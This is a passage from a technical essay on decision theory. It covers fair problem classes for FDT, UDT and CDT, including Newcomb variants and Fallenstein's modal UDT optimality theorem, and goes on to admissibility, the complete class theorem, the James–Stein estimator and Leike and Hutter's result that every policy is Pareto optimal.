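The same requirement would disqualify many comparisons in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an EDT agent and a CDT agent each know which theory they follow. The EDT agent can foresee that it will one-box and infer that box B is probably full, while the CDT agent can foresee that it will two-box and infer that box B is probably empty. They start from different beliefs, so by this standard their payoffs of $1,000,000 and $1,000 come from different problems. The comparison is valid only if the agents can't predict their own choices, which Skalse admits some will find undesirable. This is particularly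 awkward for defenders of FDT, who count Newcomb's problem among CDT's failures. If they reject DP(FDT) because the agents' beliefs differ, they can't also count the $999,000 difference against a CDT agent that knows its own theory.

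## Compare procedures only on fair problems

One response to problems like "Discrimination" is to set them aside and call a procedure best if it does at least as well as every rival on *fair* problems, where an agent's reward depends on what it does and not on how it thinks. This standard favours the logical decision theories only if Newcomb's problem counts as fair, and no theory will meet it unless diagonal problems count as unfair.

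### Acts, decisions and policies

Yudkowsky draws the boundary according to a problem's mechanism, the step-by-step recipe that computes what each agent gets. The recipe may use coin tosses and facts about the world. In an *action-determined* problem, the only information about the agent it may use is an act the agent has already performed. In a *decision-determined* problem, it may also use what the agent will choose, as long as the agent actually faces that choice at some point in the problem.

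In Newcomb's problem, the recipe uses the agent's choice twice, once to fill box B and once to hand over the boxes. It uses no information about which theory produced the choice, so the problem is decision-determined. "Discrimination" is not decision-determined because its recipe depends on whether the agent runs TDT, and Newcomb's Revenge is not because its recipe uses a choice from a different problem. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem is not decision-determined either. In a footnote, Nozick has the predictor leave box B empty if it foresees that the agent will toss a coin to decide, so two agents who both take only box B can get different amounts. Yudkowsky therefore assumes a predictor that is equally accurate about every kind of agent.

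The definition refers to the mechanism because past results can mislead. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. B looks worse, but perhaps people with a rare genotype would be ill for only a day after taking B, and none of them has tried it. Those people should take B if they know this. The outcome depends on genotype as well as the choice of vaccine, so the problem isn't decision-determined, even though everyone who made the same choice had the same result.

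*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) discounts some bad results on similar grounds. In one case, an agent can shoot at a tyrant. Hitting him is worth 10, missing him is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of the population have a brain lesion that makes them bolder but also makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80 percent shoot and always miss, while 10 percent of the others shoot and always hit. Two-thirds of those who shoot therefore have the lesion, and shooters average about −17. But if the lesion works by sometimes overriding the agent's deliberation, an FDT agent whose deliberation is in control will shoot. Its decision can't change the 20 percent chance that it has the lesion, so the expected value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, which is better than 0. Levinstein and Soares accept that shooters may do worse on average,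 and attribute this to factors that no decision theory controls.

They make a related point about Newcomb's problem. If 99 percent of blue-eyed people two-box, a predictor can forecast their choices very accurately just by looking at their eyes. A blue-eyed FDT agent that knows this will two-box, because the forecast doesn't depend on its decision. So an accurate predictor isn't enough to make Newcomb's problem decision-determined, because the forecast also has to depend on the choice itself.

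A causal decision theorist might object that a decision should bring about good effects through an act, so rewarding agents for being predictable is as arbitrary as rewarding them for believing that the sky is green. Yudkowsky replies with a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller stranded in the desert promises to pay a passing driver on reaching home, but can't lie convincingly. In Yudkowsky's version, the reward is $100 and the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol. A selfish driver who can read faces will leave behind any traveller who wouldn't pay once safe. The driver cares only about whether a rescue will bring in $100, not about how the traveller reasons.

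Yudkowsky's *Fair problem class* (2017) broadens the earlier definition of a fair problem by letting payoffs depend on agents' "choices and policies", where a policy includes what an agent would do after observations it never makes. The broader definition includes Counterfactual Mugging, which the earlier one excludes because an agent that sees tails never has to decide whether to pay.

| Class | What the payoffs may depend on | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual Mugging | "Discrimination" | Skalse's diagonal problem |
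|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-determined | Acts already performed | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Decision-determined | Also choices the agent will make | In | Out | Out | In |
| Choices and policies | Also choices it would make in other branches | In | In | Out | In |

Yudkowsky and Soares use "fair" in the wide sense, and also require the agent's beliefs to be accurate. They think FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT on all such problems, and they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem on which a rival procedure does better. But they don't have a formal definition of fairness, and their claim depends on somebody finding one.

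In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suspects that this reading of "fair" was tailored to FDT. The payoff in Newcomb's problem depends on both what the agent does and what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control, so causal decision theorists will deny that the problem is fair. And if "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often outperform FDT. The table partly supports this complaint, since the first class suits CDT, the second TDT and the third UDT. Parfit's story gives a reason to care about predictions without presupposing any of these theories, but it doesn't show that the other classes are unfair.

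The last column of the table shows a bigger difficulty for the standard. The payoffs in Skalse's problem depend on the theory XDT, but the only fact about the agent that affects them is which box it takes. So the problem passes the strictest test, which Newcomb's problem fails.

Yet Yudkowsky argues that an agent called Gloria is optimal on every decision-determined problem. Gloria knows the payoff of each choice and makes the choice with the highest one. Since the payoffs are the same for every agent, no other agent can do better. This argument assumes that Gloria can know the payoffs, which is impossible if Gloria's own procedure takes the place of XDT in Skalse's problem. If the opaque box holds $2,000, Gloria knows this and takes it, but then the rules require it to be empty. If it is empty, Gloria takes the transparent box, but then the rules require the opaque box to hold $2,000.

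### The optimality theorem for modal UDT

Fallenstein proved a formal version of the claim about Gloria for Vladimir Slepnev's modal version of UDT. In the theorem, the missing knowledge is an extra axiom. A modal UDT agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, considers its acts in order. It takes the first act for which Peano arithmetic proves "if I take this act, I get this outcome". If there is no such proof for any act and outcome, it takes act 1. Modal UDT is an idealisation, because no ordinary program can always recognise when no proof exists.

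We can also let the agent use an extra axiom φ. Peano arithmetic with this axiom proves a sentence ψ exactly when Peano arithmetic alone proves φ → ψ, so the agent now looks for sentences that satisfy □(φ → ψ). Fallenstein's theorem is that for every provably fair modal problem, there is a true φ with which modal UDT gets the best outcome that any agent can get. (Kenny Easwaran, Soares and Fallenstein had already proved a similar result for agents that search only for proofs up to a certain length.)

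In a fair problem, each act leads to one particular outcome, whoever takes it. Let φ be the list of these facts, j the best outcome on the list, and i the first act that leads to j. With φ as an axiom, the agent can prove "if I take act i, I get outcome j", so its search stops at that pair at the latest. If it stopped at an earlier pair, the agent would take that act and, because its axioms are true, get the outcome it had proved. That outcome can't be better than j, because no act leads to a better one. It also can't be j itself, because the act would have to come before i, and i is the first act that leads to j. So the agent takes act i and gets j.

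For example, the "evil" problem for plain modal UDT (modal UDT without extra axioms) gives the better of two outcomes to any agent that acts differently from plain modal UDT. Plain modal UDT can prove that it won't get the better outcome. A proof that act 1 leads to that outcome would therefore also yield a proof that it doesn't take act 1. But it would take act 1 on finding the first proof, so arithmetic would have proved something false. The same reasoning rules out a proof for act 2. The agent then moves on to the worse outcome, proves that act 1 leads to it, and takes act 1. An agent that takes act 2 therefore gets the better outcome.

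Peano arithmetic can't complete this argument, because the argument relies on arithmetic not proving falsehoods. Adding the true axiom that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove its own inconsistency, written ¬□□⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction, is enough. Modal UDT with this axiom can prove that plain modal UDT takes act 1, so it takes act 2 and gets the better outcome. But the added axiom makes it a different theory, with an evil problem of its own.

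The optimality theorem is therefore compatible with the impossibility theorem, in which we choose a theory first and then build a problem that defeats it. In the optimality theorem, we find the axioms after choosing the problem they must solve.

In *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein proves a stronger version of the result, suggested by a commenter called Paul. Modal UDT does at least as well as a given rival on a provably fair problem if UDT's axioms prove which action the rival takes and which outcome it gets. Suppose they prove that the rival takes action 3 and gets the second-best outcome. Because the problem is provably fair, they also prove that the UDT agent would get this outcome by taking action 3, so its search ends with that outcome or a better one.

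Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that the axioms don't have to be tailored to each problem and rival. The sentences ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥, ¬□□□⊥ and so on form a series of increasingly strong consistency axioms. Any sentence of provability logic without variables can be proved or refuted with an axiom far enough along the series, including every statement about which act leads to which outcome. Using a stronger axiom than necessary does no harm, so for any finite list of provably fair problems, a single axiom makes modal UDT optimal on the whole list, which never includes the evil problem for the resulting theory.

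### When the predictor relies on proof

These theorems cover problems that find out what the agent does by running it. Newcomb's problem can take this form if the predictor runs the agent's program. Other predictors reason about the agent without running it, and with these predictors no modal theory does best on both of two very simple problems.

Suppose an agent can go left or right. In the Left problem, it gets the better outcome if Peano arithmetic proves that it goes left, and the worse outcome otherwise. In the Right problem, it gets the better outcome if Peano arithmetic proves that it goes right, and the worse outcome otherwise. An agent that always goes left succeeds in the Left problem because its behaviour is easy to prove. For the same reason, an agent that always goes right succeeds in the Right problem. It seems an agent could succeed in both by checking which problem it faces.

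No modal theory can do this. A modal theory's choice can depend on its problem only through which statements Peano arithmetic proves. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement in both problems, so the theory would choose the same direction in both. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional statement.

Suppose a modal theory succeeded in both problems. Peano arithmetic would have to prove that the theory goes left in one and right in the other. Together with the conditional statement, this would give a proof that arithmetic is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, every modal theory fails in at least one of the two problems.

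This same pair defeats every modal theory, whereas a diagonal problem is designed to defeat one particular theory. The coin example was similar, because no estimator could match every fixed guess.

Neither problem is fair in Fallenstein's sense. Two agents may both go left, but if Peano arithmetic can prove this about only one of them, only that one gets the better outcome. So the optimality theorem still stands, but it doesn't cover a predictor that fills box B only if it can prove that the agent will one-box, or FairBot, a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that the other player cooperates. An agent that is too hard to predict loses FairBot's cooperation even if the agent would have cooperated.

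### Agent Simulates Predictor

Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor and learn whether box B is full. It then seems to have no reason to leave $1,000 behind, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can work out in general terms that such an agent will take both boxes, so it leaves box B empty. A simple program that always takes only box B gets $1,000,000.

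An agent that searches for proofs can have a worse problem. In the formal models discussed under *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, the agent's axioms don't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The agent can prove that one-boxing would earn it $0, but not that it would earn it $1,000,000. Two-boxing is then arguably correct given what the agent knows, but it is worrying that the agent can prove only the discouraging result about one-boxing.

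In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* (2019), Chris Leong asked whether an agent should be expected to do well on this problem. As in Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds only to the agent's choice, but it may make mistakes about agents above a certain level of complexity, so how an agent chooses also affects what it gets. One commenter had defined three basically equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, using games, programs with unlimited powers of proof, and formulas of provability logic respectively, and found that Agent Simulates Predictor fit none of them. The commenter hadn't managed to define a fair class for ordinary programs, the only kind anyone can run.

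Another reply was that the problem is fair over a long series of such encounters. By each new encounter, the agent and the predictor have enough computing power to know what happened in all the earlier ones. A predictor that learns from experience will eventually recognise any stable pattern of choices, whatever program produces it, so only the agent's policy matters in the long run. I think this reply is right about the series, but it changes the problem, because an agent that meets the predictor once doesn't benefit from what the predictor would eventually have learned.

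A simple bargaining game has the same structure. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human expects the UDT agent to predict the human's number, and writes 9. The agent predicts this, so its best choice is 1. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1, even though the agent is the better predictor.

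### King's ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game in Christopher King's *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, each player demands a positive whole number of dollars, and the opponent follows a logical decision theory (LDT). An LDT agent playing against its own copy averages at most $5, because the situation is symmetrical and the two players can't get more than $10 between them. A natural rock that always demands $9 gets it, but only because the opponent treats it specially, which makes the game unfair.

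King also has a more general argument, which doesn't depend on that difference in treatment. Let X be any procedure. If X always names $1 against the $9 rock, then the rock gets $9 in the game against X, while another X agent averages at most $5 in that game. If X sometimes names more than $1 against the rock, it averages less than $1 in the game against the rock, while an agent that always names $1 gets $1.

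The game against the rock is fair, since the payoff depends only on the number the agent names. The game against X is also fair if X predicts the other player's number and names 10 minus that number, regardless of how the other player chose it. Anybody who names 9 then gets $9, except another X agent. If it named 9, its copy would do the same and both would get nothing. This is a diagonal problem in the form of a bargaining game.

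One commenter pointed to an existing proposal that LDT agents should give in to greedy demands only some of the time. If an LDT agent gives in to a demand for $9 with a probability slightly below 5/9, the other player averages slightly less than $5 and so gains nothing by being greedy. If the LDT agent treats every such demand this way, rocks lose their advantage over it. But against a real rock it averages less than 56 cents, when it could have had a dollar by always giving in. It could give in to natural rocks and resist everyone else, but then a natural rock does better against it than another LDT agent does. That last loss comes from a game that counts as unfair, so whether it is evidence against LDT depends on how fairness is defined.

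King objected that if playing against an LDT agent isn't a fair problem, then LDT agents aren't fair either, and that playing against a copy of oneself is a reasonable problem. A commenter replied that in practice nobody can choose to be a natural rock. If a developer builds an AI that always demands $9, an LDT opponent will treat the demand as the developer's strategy, and the AI will average a little under $5. This is a good reason not to build such an AI, but it doesn't answer King's objection to the definition of a fair problem. A definition that excludes contests between agents that reason about each other leaves out many of the problems that motivated the logical decision theories.

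### Can fairness exclude diagonal problems but not Newcomb's?

Tests based on how the payoffs depend on the agent's behaviour can't separate fair problems from unfair ones, since Skalse's problem passes more of them than Newcomb's does. A rule against problems that mention a particular decision theory is also hard to apply, because the mention may not be labelled. In Fallenstein's construction, the sentence B describes a theory's choice but is written only as a statement about what arithmetic proves. No general method can enforce the rule, because none can tell whether two programs always behave the same way. The rule would also forbid a game against an opponent whose program is public.

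Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a better idea in a footnote. They imagine someone who punishes anyone who takes the same action as a copy of an FDT agent. An FDT agent always loses this game, while a CDT agent may win. They think we should compare the FDT agent's result with the CDT agent's result in the corresponding game, which uses a copy of a CDT agent. Each agent then plays against a copy that uses its own theory.

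This works well in the examples from drnickbone and Skalse. In Problem 1, Omega now simulates the agent it faces, which turns the problem into Newcomb's, where TDT agents get $1,000,000 and CDT agents get $1,000. In Skalse's problem, the opaque box is now empty for anyone whose theory permits taking it, so an agent whose theory recommends the transparent box gets $1,000, the most anyone can get. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to make the substitution in a principled way for every problem, or whether a counterpart always exists.

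A case from Schwarz shows why this is hard. An agent has to decide whether to have children, which would make its life miserable. It has reason to believe that its father faced the same choice and followed FDT. An FDT agent reasons that if FDT advised against having children, it would probably never have been born. It prefers a miserable life to no life, so it has children. A CDT agent with the same father doesn't have children and lives more happily. If we treat the father's theory as a blank and fill it with whichever theory we are testing on the child, the CDT agent gets a CDT father, who would probably have had no children, and FDT looks better. But the father is a particular person with a particular history, so it is odd to replace him whenever we test a different theory on his child.

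Fallenstein's theorem suggests another restriction, which is to judge modal UDT only on provably fair problems where its axioms are enough to prove what outcome each act leads to. The theorem's proof shows that modal UDT is optimal on all of these problems. Newcomb's problem is one of them if the predictor runs the agent, because it is then easy to prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. The evil problem for modal UDT is excluded because the payoffs can't be proved from modal UDT's axioms.

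A definition of fairness can include Newcomb's problem and exclude an agent's own diagonal problem, but which problems count as fair then depends on the agent's axioms. Modal UDT can't work out the payoffs in its evil problem, so its result there doesn't count against it, even though a simple rival may do very well. This leaves only the requirement that an agent that knows the payoff of each choice should make the choice with the highest payoff. Causal decision theorists reject even this when a choice has a high payoff only because somebody predicted it.

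## Admissibility: rule out only what is beaten everywhere

We can ask less of the procedure instead of narrowing the class of problems. A procedure is admissible if no available alternative dominates it, even if it isn't the best one on any problem.

Admissibility is a weak demand, but it is hard to argue with. Somebody who swaps a dominated procedure for one that dominates it can't do worse in expectation, whatever the true state is, so the case for swapping doesn't depend on their prior or on how much they fear the worst case. Polson and Zantedeschi call admissible rules "no-shame" rules, after the philosopher Bernard Williams, who distinguished guilt at breaking an external rule from shame at falling below a standard one accepts oneself. Using a dominated rule is shameful in this sense because the rule falls short by the loss function its user chose.

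### The risk set

With two states, we can draw each procedure as a point on a graph, with its risk in state 1 on the horizontal axis and its risk in state 2 on the vertical axis. The points for all available procedures form the *risk set*. Points further down and further left are better. The admissible procedures make up the *lower boundary* of the set, where reducing the risk in one state always increases it in the other.

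The forum writer abramdemski (2018), in *Complete Class*, gives an example with two possible worlds and three acts, which pay 1 and 10, 2 and 2, and 10 and 1. Subtracting each payoff from 10 turns it into a loss:

| Act | Loss in world 1 | Loss in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 9 |
| A or C, by the toss of a fair coin | 4.5 | 4.5 |

None of the three acts dominates another, but no agent that minimizes its average loss under a prior would choose B. If world 1 has probability p, the average loss is 9p for A and 9(1−p) for C. The smaller of these is never above 4.5, while the loss for B is always 8.

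Admissibility also rules out B once the agent can toss coins, because the mixture of A and C has lower risk in both worlds. By varying the odds, the agent can reach any point on the line between A and C, and B lies above that line. Mixing makes every risk set of this kind *convex*, meaning it contains the whole line between any two of its points.

### The complete class theorem

Every admissible procedure in this example is a Bayes rule. A has the lowest average loss if p is at most 1/2, C does if p is at least 1/2, and all their mixtures tie with them at exactly 1/2. The *complete class theorem*, which goes back to Wald, generalises this. If there are finitely many states, acts and possible observations, every admissible procedure is a Bayes rule for some prior.

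The proof is mostly a picture. Take an admissible procedure and call its point r. Any point that would dominate r lies in the quadrant below and to the left of it, and the risk set contains no such point. The quadrant and the risk set are both convex and don't overlap, so we can draw a straight line through r that has the quadrant on one side and the risk set on the other. This line can't slope upwards, because it would then cut through the quadrant. Its equation is therefore

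w₁x + w₂y = c,

where neither weight is negative, and we can scale the weights so that they add up to 1. These weights are the prior. Every point in the risk set has a weighted average of at least c, and r has exactly c, so the procedure at r minimises average risk under that prior. With more than two states, a plane or hyperplane replaces the line.

Not every Bayes rule is admissible, although both abramdemski and van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, state the theorem as an equivalence. Suppose we add an act D with a loss of 0 in world 1 and 10 in world 2. An agent that is certain of world 1 finds D as good as C, so D is a Bayes rule for that agent's prior, but C dominates it. Polson and Zantedeschi show that a Bayes rule can't be dominated if there are finitely many states and the prior gives some weight to each.

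We can't insist on such priors, because some admissible rules need a prior that ignores certain states. A commenter on abramdemski's post gave the example of forecasting a single coin toss under squared error. Always giving heads a probability of zero is admissible, because no other forecast does as well if the coin lands tails. But the best forecast is higher under any prior that gives heads a positive probability, so forecasting zero is a Bayes rule only for somebody certain of tails. The fixed guess of 1/2 for a coin's bias is likewise a Bayes rule only for somebody certain that the coin is fair.

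With infinitely many states, the theorem shows only that, under further conditions, every admissible rule is either a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules. For example, the observed proportion X/16 is the limit of the Bayes rules (X+a)/(16+2a) as a shrinks to zero. The conditions mainly ensure that a sequence of rules has a limit that is also an available rule, and that the limit's risk isn't higher than the risks of the rules approaching it.

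### Does this show that agents should have priors?

Van Rooyen concludes that Bayesian methods supply every rule a sensible decision maker should use, and that choosing an admissible rule amounts to choosing a prior. Abramdemski considers this the best foundation for the view that agents should use probabilities and expected utility.

The better-known arguments rely on exploitation. In a Dutch book, a bookmaker offers an agent with inconsistent beliefs a set of bets that together are certain to lose the agent money. In a money pump, an agent prefers strawberry ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to strawberry, and pays for each swap around the cycle. Abramdemski objects that these hypothetical games may have little to do with the decisions an agent actually faces, and that believing something isn't the same as being willing to bet on it. The complete class theorem applies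 to the agent's actual decisions. Someone can help correct the agent by pointing to a procedure that would serve it better in every world.

An argument for using probabilities shouldn't assume them, but the proof seems to do so twice. It gives each observation a probability in each state, and it uses coin tosses to mix procedures. Abramdemski removes the first assumption by treating observation errors as part of the world, so "it is zero degrees and the thermometer shows one" and "it is zero degrees and the thermometer shows zero" are separate worlds.

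For the second, abramdemski sketches a way to make the coins part of the world too. This is harder because, if heads and tails are different worlds, tossing a coin between A and C no longer beats B in all of them. In world 1, the coin may select A and give the agent a loss of 9 instead of 8. The agent must already have some way to weigh the outcome on heads against the outcome on tails, which abramdemski gets from further assumptions about the agent's preferences within each world.

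Another problem is that the weights in the theorem needn't be beliefs. Abramdemski points out that the same proof works with people in place of possible worlds, as in Kasy's analogy. The weights are then welfare weights, and the result is close to the economist John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. A commenter drew the more damaging conclusion that the theorem lets us *rationalise* an admissible choice as maximising a weighted sum, but doesn't show that the agent chose it that way. Suppose an agent tosses a coin between A and C because this gives the smallest worst-case loss. It acts like a Bayesian who considers the two worlds equally likely, but so does an agent that always picks A, so the prior doesn't explain why the first agent tossed the coin. Abramdemski basically agreed.

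So the theorem shows that a sensible procedure is compatible with some prior, but does not help in choosing one. Van Rooyen adds that admissible rules may be hard to implement, in which case a dominated rule that an agent can run may be worth having.

The theorem can also fail when there is a predictor, because mixing two procedures no longer averages their risks. Suppose an agent goes left or right, and a predictor runs a separate simulation of it that tosses its own coins. In world 1 the agent gets $100 if it and the simulation both go left, and in world 2 it gets $100 if both go right. If it goes left with probability q, it averages $100 × q² in world 1 and $100 × (1−q)² in world 2. Raising q helps in world 1 and hurts in world 2, so every value of q is admissible, including 1/2, which averages $25 in each world. But under any prior over the two worlds, either always going left or always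 going right averages at least $50, so tossing a fair coin is admissible but isn't a Bayes rule for any prior. Abramdemski leaves open whether a complete class theorem makes sense for agents that have to reason about themselves.

### The James–Stein estimator

In 1955, the statistician Charles Stein proved that admissibility rules out one of the most common estimators in statistics, even though the criterion might seem too weak to rule out anything people would seriously use.

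Suppose we want to estimate k unknown numbers, θ₁ to θₖ. We have one measurement of each, X₁ to Xₖ, with independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1. The loss is the total squared error over all k estimates. The obvious method is to estimate each number by its own measurement. Each estimate has an expected squared error of 1, so the risk is k, whatever the true numbers are.

Stein and Willard James published a better method in 1961. Choose any guess mᵢ for each number in advance, and let S be the sum of the squared distances (Xᵢ − mᵢ)². The James–Stein estimate of θᵢ is

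mᵢ + (1 − (k−2)/S)(Xᵢ − mᵢ).

This usually pulls each measurement towards its guess, and it pulls harder if the measurements as a group are close to the guesses. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, give an upper bound on its risk when k is at least 3:

k − (k−2)² / (k − 2 + the sum of (θᵢ − mᵢ)²).

This is below k for all values of the unknown numbers, so the James–Stein estimator dominates the obvious one. If every guess is right, the risk is only 2, even with a hundred numbers to estimate. If the guesses are far off, S is usually very large and the estimates hardly move.

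To see why three dimensions matter, suppose we replace k−2 in the estimator with some other constant c. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* proves the theorem with an identity that, for k of at least 3, gives the risk of this more general estimator as

k − [2c(k−2) − c²] × E(1/S),

where E stands for the expected value. The term c² is the cost of moving the estimates away from the data, and 2c(k−2) is the benefit. The benefit contains k−2 because each of the k measurements contributes one unit, while the dependence of S on the measurements takes away two. Any c between 0 and 2(k−2) reduces the risk, and c = k−2 reduces it most. With two numbers to estimate, that range is empty. In one or two dimensions, the measurements themselves are admissible.

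The method is easier to understand as an imitation of a Bayes rule. If the true numbers are spread around the guesses with variance A, the best estimate multiplies each measurement's distance from its guess by 1 − 1/(A+1). A is unknown, so James–Stein uses (k−2)/S as an estimate of 1/(A+1). As A grows, the Bayes rule approaches the plain measurements, so they are a limit of Bayes rules. They are still inadmissible in three or more dimensions, so the converse of the complete class theorem for infinitely many states is false.

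The James–Stein estimator is itself inadmissible. If S is smaller than k−2, the multiplier is negative and the estimate falls on the opposite side of the guess from the data. Replacing negative multipliers with zero lowers the risk everywhere.

Efron and Morris tried the method on 18 baseball players. They took each player's batting average, the share of attempts that end in a hit, over his first 45 official attempts in the 1970 season, and used it to predict his average over the rest of the season. They first rescaled the averages so that each had a variance of about 1. They then pulled them towards the mean of the group instead of towards guesses made in advance, which replaces k−2 with k−3 in the formula. Each prediction kept only 21 percent of the player's distance from the mean. Some of the results, converted back to batting averages, were:

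| Player | First 45 attempts | James–Stein prediction | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Santo | .244 | .259 | .269 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

On the rescaled data, the total squared error was 17.56 for the players' own early averages and 5.01 for James–Stein, a ratio of 3.5. James–Stein was closer for 15 of the 18 players.

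James–Stein lets Clemente's hits affect the prediction about Munson, which seems absurd, but the theorem is about the total error. It doesn't guarantee a better estimate for any particular player. Clemente was one of the three for whom James–Stein did worse. Other seasons had shown that he was an exceptional hitter, but the method treated much of his early success as luck. Efron and Morris note that the risk for a single number can be as much as k/4 times that of the plain measurement. In a simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, nine true values lay between −0.81 and 1.89 and a tenth was 4. James–Stein reduced the total error from 10.12 to 8.13, but nearly doubled the error for the tenth value, from 1.08 to 2.04.

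Anyone who cares only about Clemente can therefore keep using his own average, which is admissible when the loss counts only his error. Efron and Morris also describe a compromise that limits how far an estimate can move from its measurement. In the baseball example, one limit reduces the maximum risk for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 and keeps 80 percent of the method's savings.

### Admissible by which criterion?

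A rule can also satisfy one standard and be inadmissible by another. Polson and Zantedeschi show this with a rule that forecasts the next coin toss using the proportion of heads so far. After three heads in four tosses, the forecast is 0.75. If we treat this as the probability of heads, the next forecast will be 4/5 with probability 0.75 and 3/5 with probability 0.25, which averages 0.75 again. A forecaster who trusts the current forecast therefore has no reason to expect it to rise or fall on average.

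Yet this forecast is inadmissible under log loss, because its loss can be infinite after a run of identical tosses. A fair coin gives sixteen identical tosses only about once in 33,000 tries, but that is enough to make the risk infinite. The forecaster's check uses the forecast's probabilities, whereas admissibility depends on the coin's actual probabilities.

Polson and Zantedeschi then prove a more general result about systems with several parts. Their motivation is that developers may train an AI model under one scoring rule, monitor it with a running statistical test, and add a layer that reports its uncertainty. Polson and Zantedeschi consider four components, each with its own standard:

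- a forecaster, which no other forecaster may dominate
- a running test, which must control false alarms whenever the analyst stops, without wasting evidence
- a method for producing prediction sets, which must contain the truth at a stated rate and be no wider than necessary
- an online strategy, whose average risk must approach the best possible level over time

For any two of these standards, Polson and Zantedeschi construct a system that meets the first and fails the second. For example, a system can have the narrowest valid prediction sets in a given family and still use the bad coin forecast. They acknowledge that this may look true by definition, since the standards apply to different components, and they don't claim that the standards conflict in practice. But the theorem means that a guarantee for one component doesn't extend to the rest of the system.

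### In an unknown environment, every policy is admissible

James–Stein can dominate the plain measurements because the class of problems is narrow. In every problem, each Xᵢ is a noisy measurement of θᵢ. An AI agent may know far less about its environment, and admissibility can then rule out nothing.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study agents that repeatedly act and then receive an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy's value in an environment is its expected total reward, with later rewards weighted less. The problem class contains every computable environment. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent for this class, is Pareto optimal, the learning theorists' term for admissible. Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is also Pareto optimal.

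Suppose some rival dominates a policy π. The rival must do better than π in at least one environment. There must therefore be a history h that both policies can produce, after which they take different acts while later rewards still count. Let k be the step at which they differ. We can now build an environment that works as follows:

- Before step k, it returns the observations and rewards in h, whatever the agent does.
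- If the agent's act at step k is the one that π takes, it pays a reward of 1 at every step from then on.
- If the agent does anything else at step k, it pays 0 at every step from then on.

Both policies reach step k with the same rewards. From then on, π gets the maximum reward and the rival gets none. The rival does worse than π in this environment, so it doesn't dominate π.

Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", because in each one a policy outperforms a rival. The environment is computable even if π is not, since its program only has to store one finite history and one act. It passes through a fixed series of states and then enters one of two permanent ones, so the theorem holds even for the class of environments with finitely many states.

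An agent that presses the left button forever is admissible, because a more sensible agent will do worse than it in some environment. For example, if the sensible agent first presses the right button at step 5, there is an environment in which only agents that press left at that step can earn anything afterwards.

This weakens the argument from admissibility to priors. Abramdemski's version assumes a finite set of worlds, but a finite set can still include the buddy environments. If an agent acts for ten steps and can receive only finitely many observations and rewards, there are finitely many deterministic environments, and the buddy environments are among them. Unless the class of environments leaves some of them out, admissibility doesn't rule out any policy.

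### With a known problem, nothing need be admissible

An agent that knows exactly which problem it faces can have the opposite difficulty. Skalse's patched theory XDT+ copes with DP(XDT) but has a diagonal problem of its own. Skalse doesn't go on to discuss admissibility. The patch does lead to a conclusion about it, but the step is not Skalse's and needs some assumptions:

- Every procedure is deterministic, so XDT takes exactly one of the two boxes in DP(XDT).
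- In each problem, the payoff depends only on the agent's act in that problem. In particular, no other problem asks what the agent would do in DP(XDT).
- The class contains the diagonal problem of every available procedure.
- If a procedure is available, so is any patched version of it.

Suppose XDT+ takes the other box in DP(XDT) and does the same as XDT everywhere else. It gets $1,000 more than XDT in DP(XDT) and the same amount in every other problem, so it dominates XDT. The same construction works for any available procedure, so none of them is admissible. XDT++ dominates XDT+, a further patch dominates XDT++, and so on. Even a procedure that includes all these patches has its own diagonal problem, so another procedure dominates it too.

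The third assumption is essential. If the class contained only the diagonal problems of ten particular theories, an eleventh theory could make the winning choice in all ten, because its own diagonal problem would be outside the class. Nothing would then dominate it.

When every procedure is inadmissible, being dominated is no longer a good reason to reject one. Suppose somebody offers to pay us any whole number of dollars we name. Every answer is worse than some other answer, but a million is still much better than three. Similarly, a patch that gains $1,000 in one peculiar problem matters much less than how well a procedure does on likely problems.

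Relaxing the second assumption can reverse the result. Suppose we add a problem that pays $1 to any agent that would choose as XDT does in DP(XDT). XDT gets this dollar and XDT+ doesn't, so XDT+ no longer dominates XDT. If we add a problem like this for every procedure and every choice it makes, all procedures become admissible, just as all policies are in Leike and Hutter's theorem. Like Newcomb's Revenge, these problems pay agents for what they would do in a different problem. With the other assumptions in place, admissibility rules out every procedure if the class leaves such problems out, and none if it includes them all.

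## Bayes risk: average over problems under a prior

Dominance ignores how likely each problem is and how much is at stake in it. An average takes account of both. Give each problem in the class a weight, so that the weights add up to 1, and score a procedure π by

B(π) = Σ wᵢVᵢ(π),

where wᵢ is the weight of problem i and Vᵢ(π) is the procedure's expected payoff there. The weights are the prior, and the procedure with the highest score has the lowest Bayes risk.

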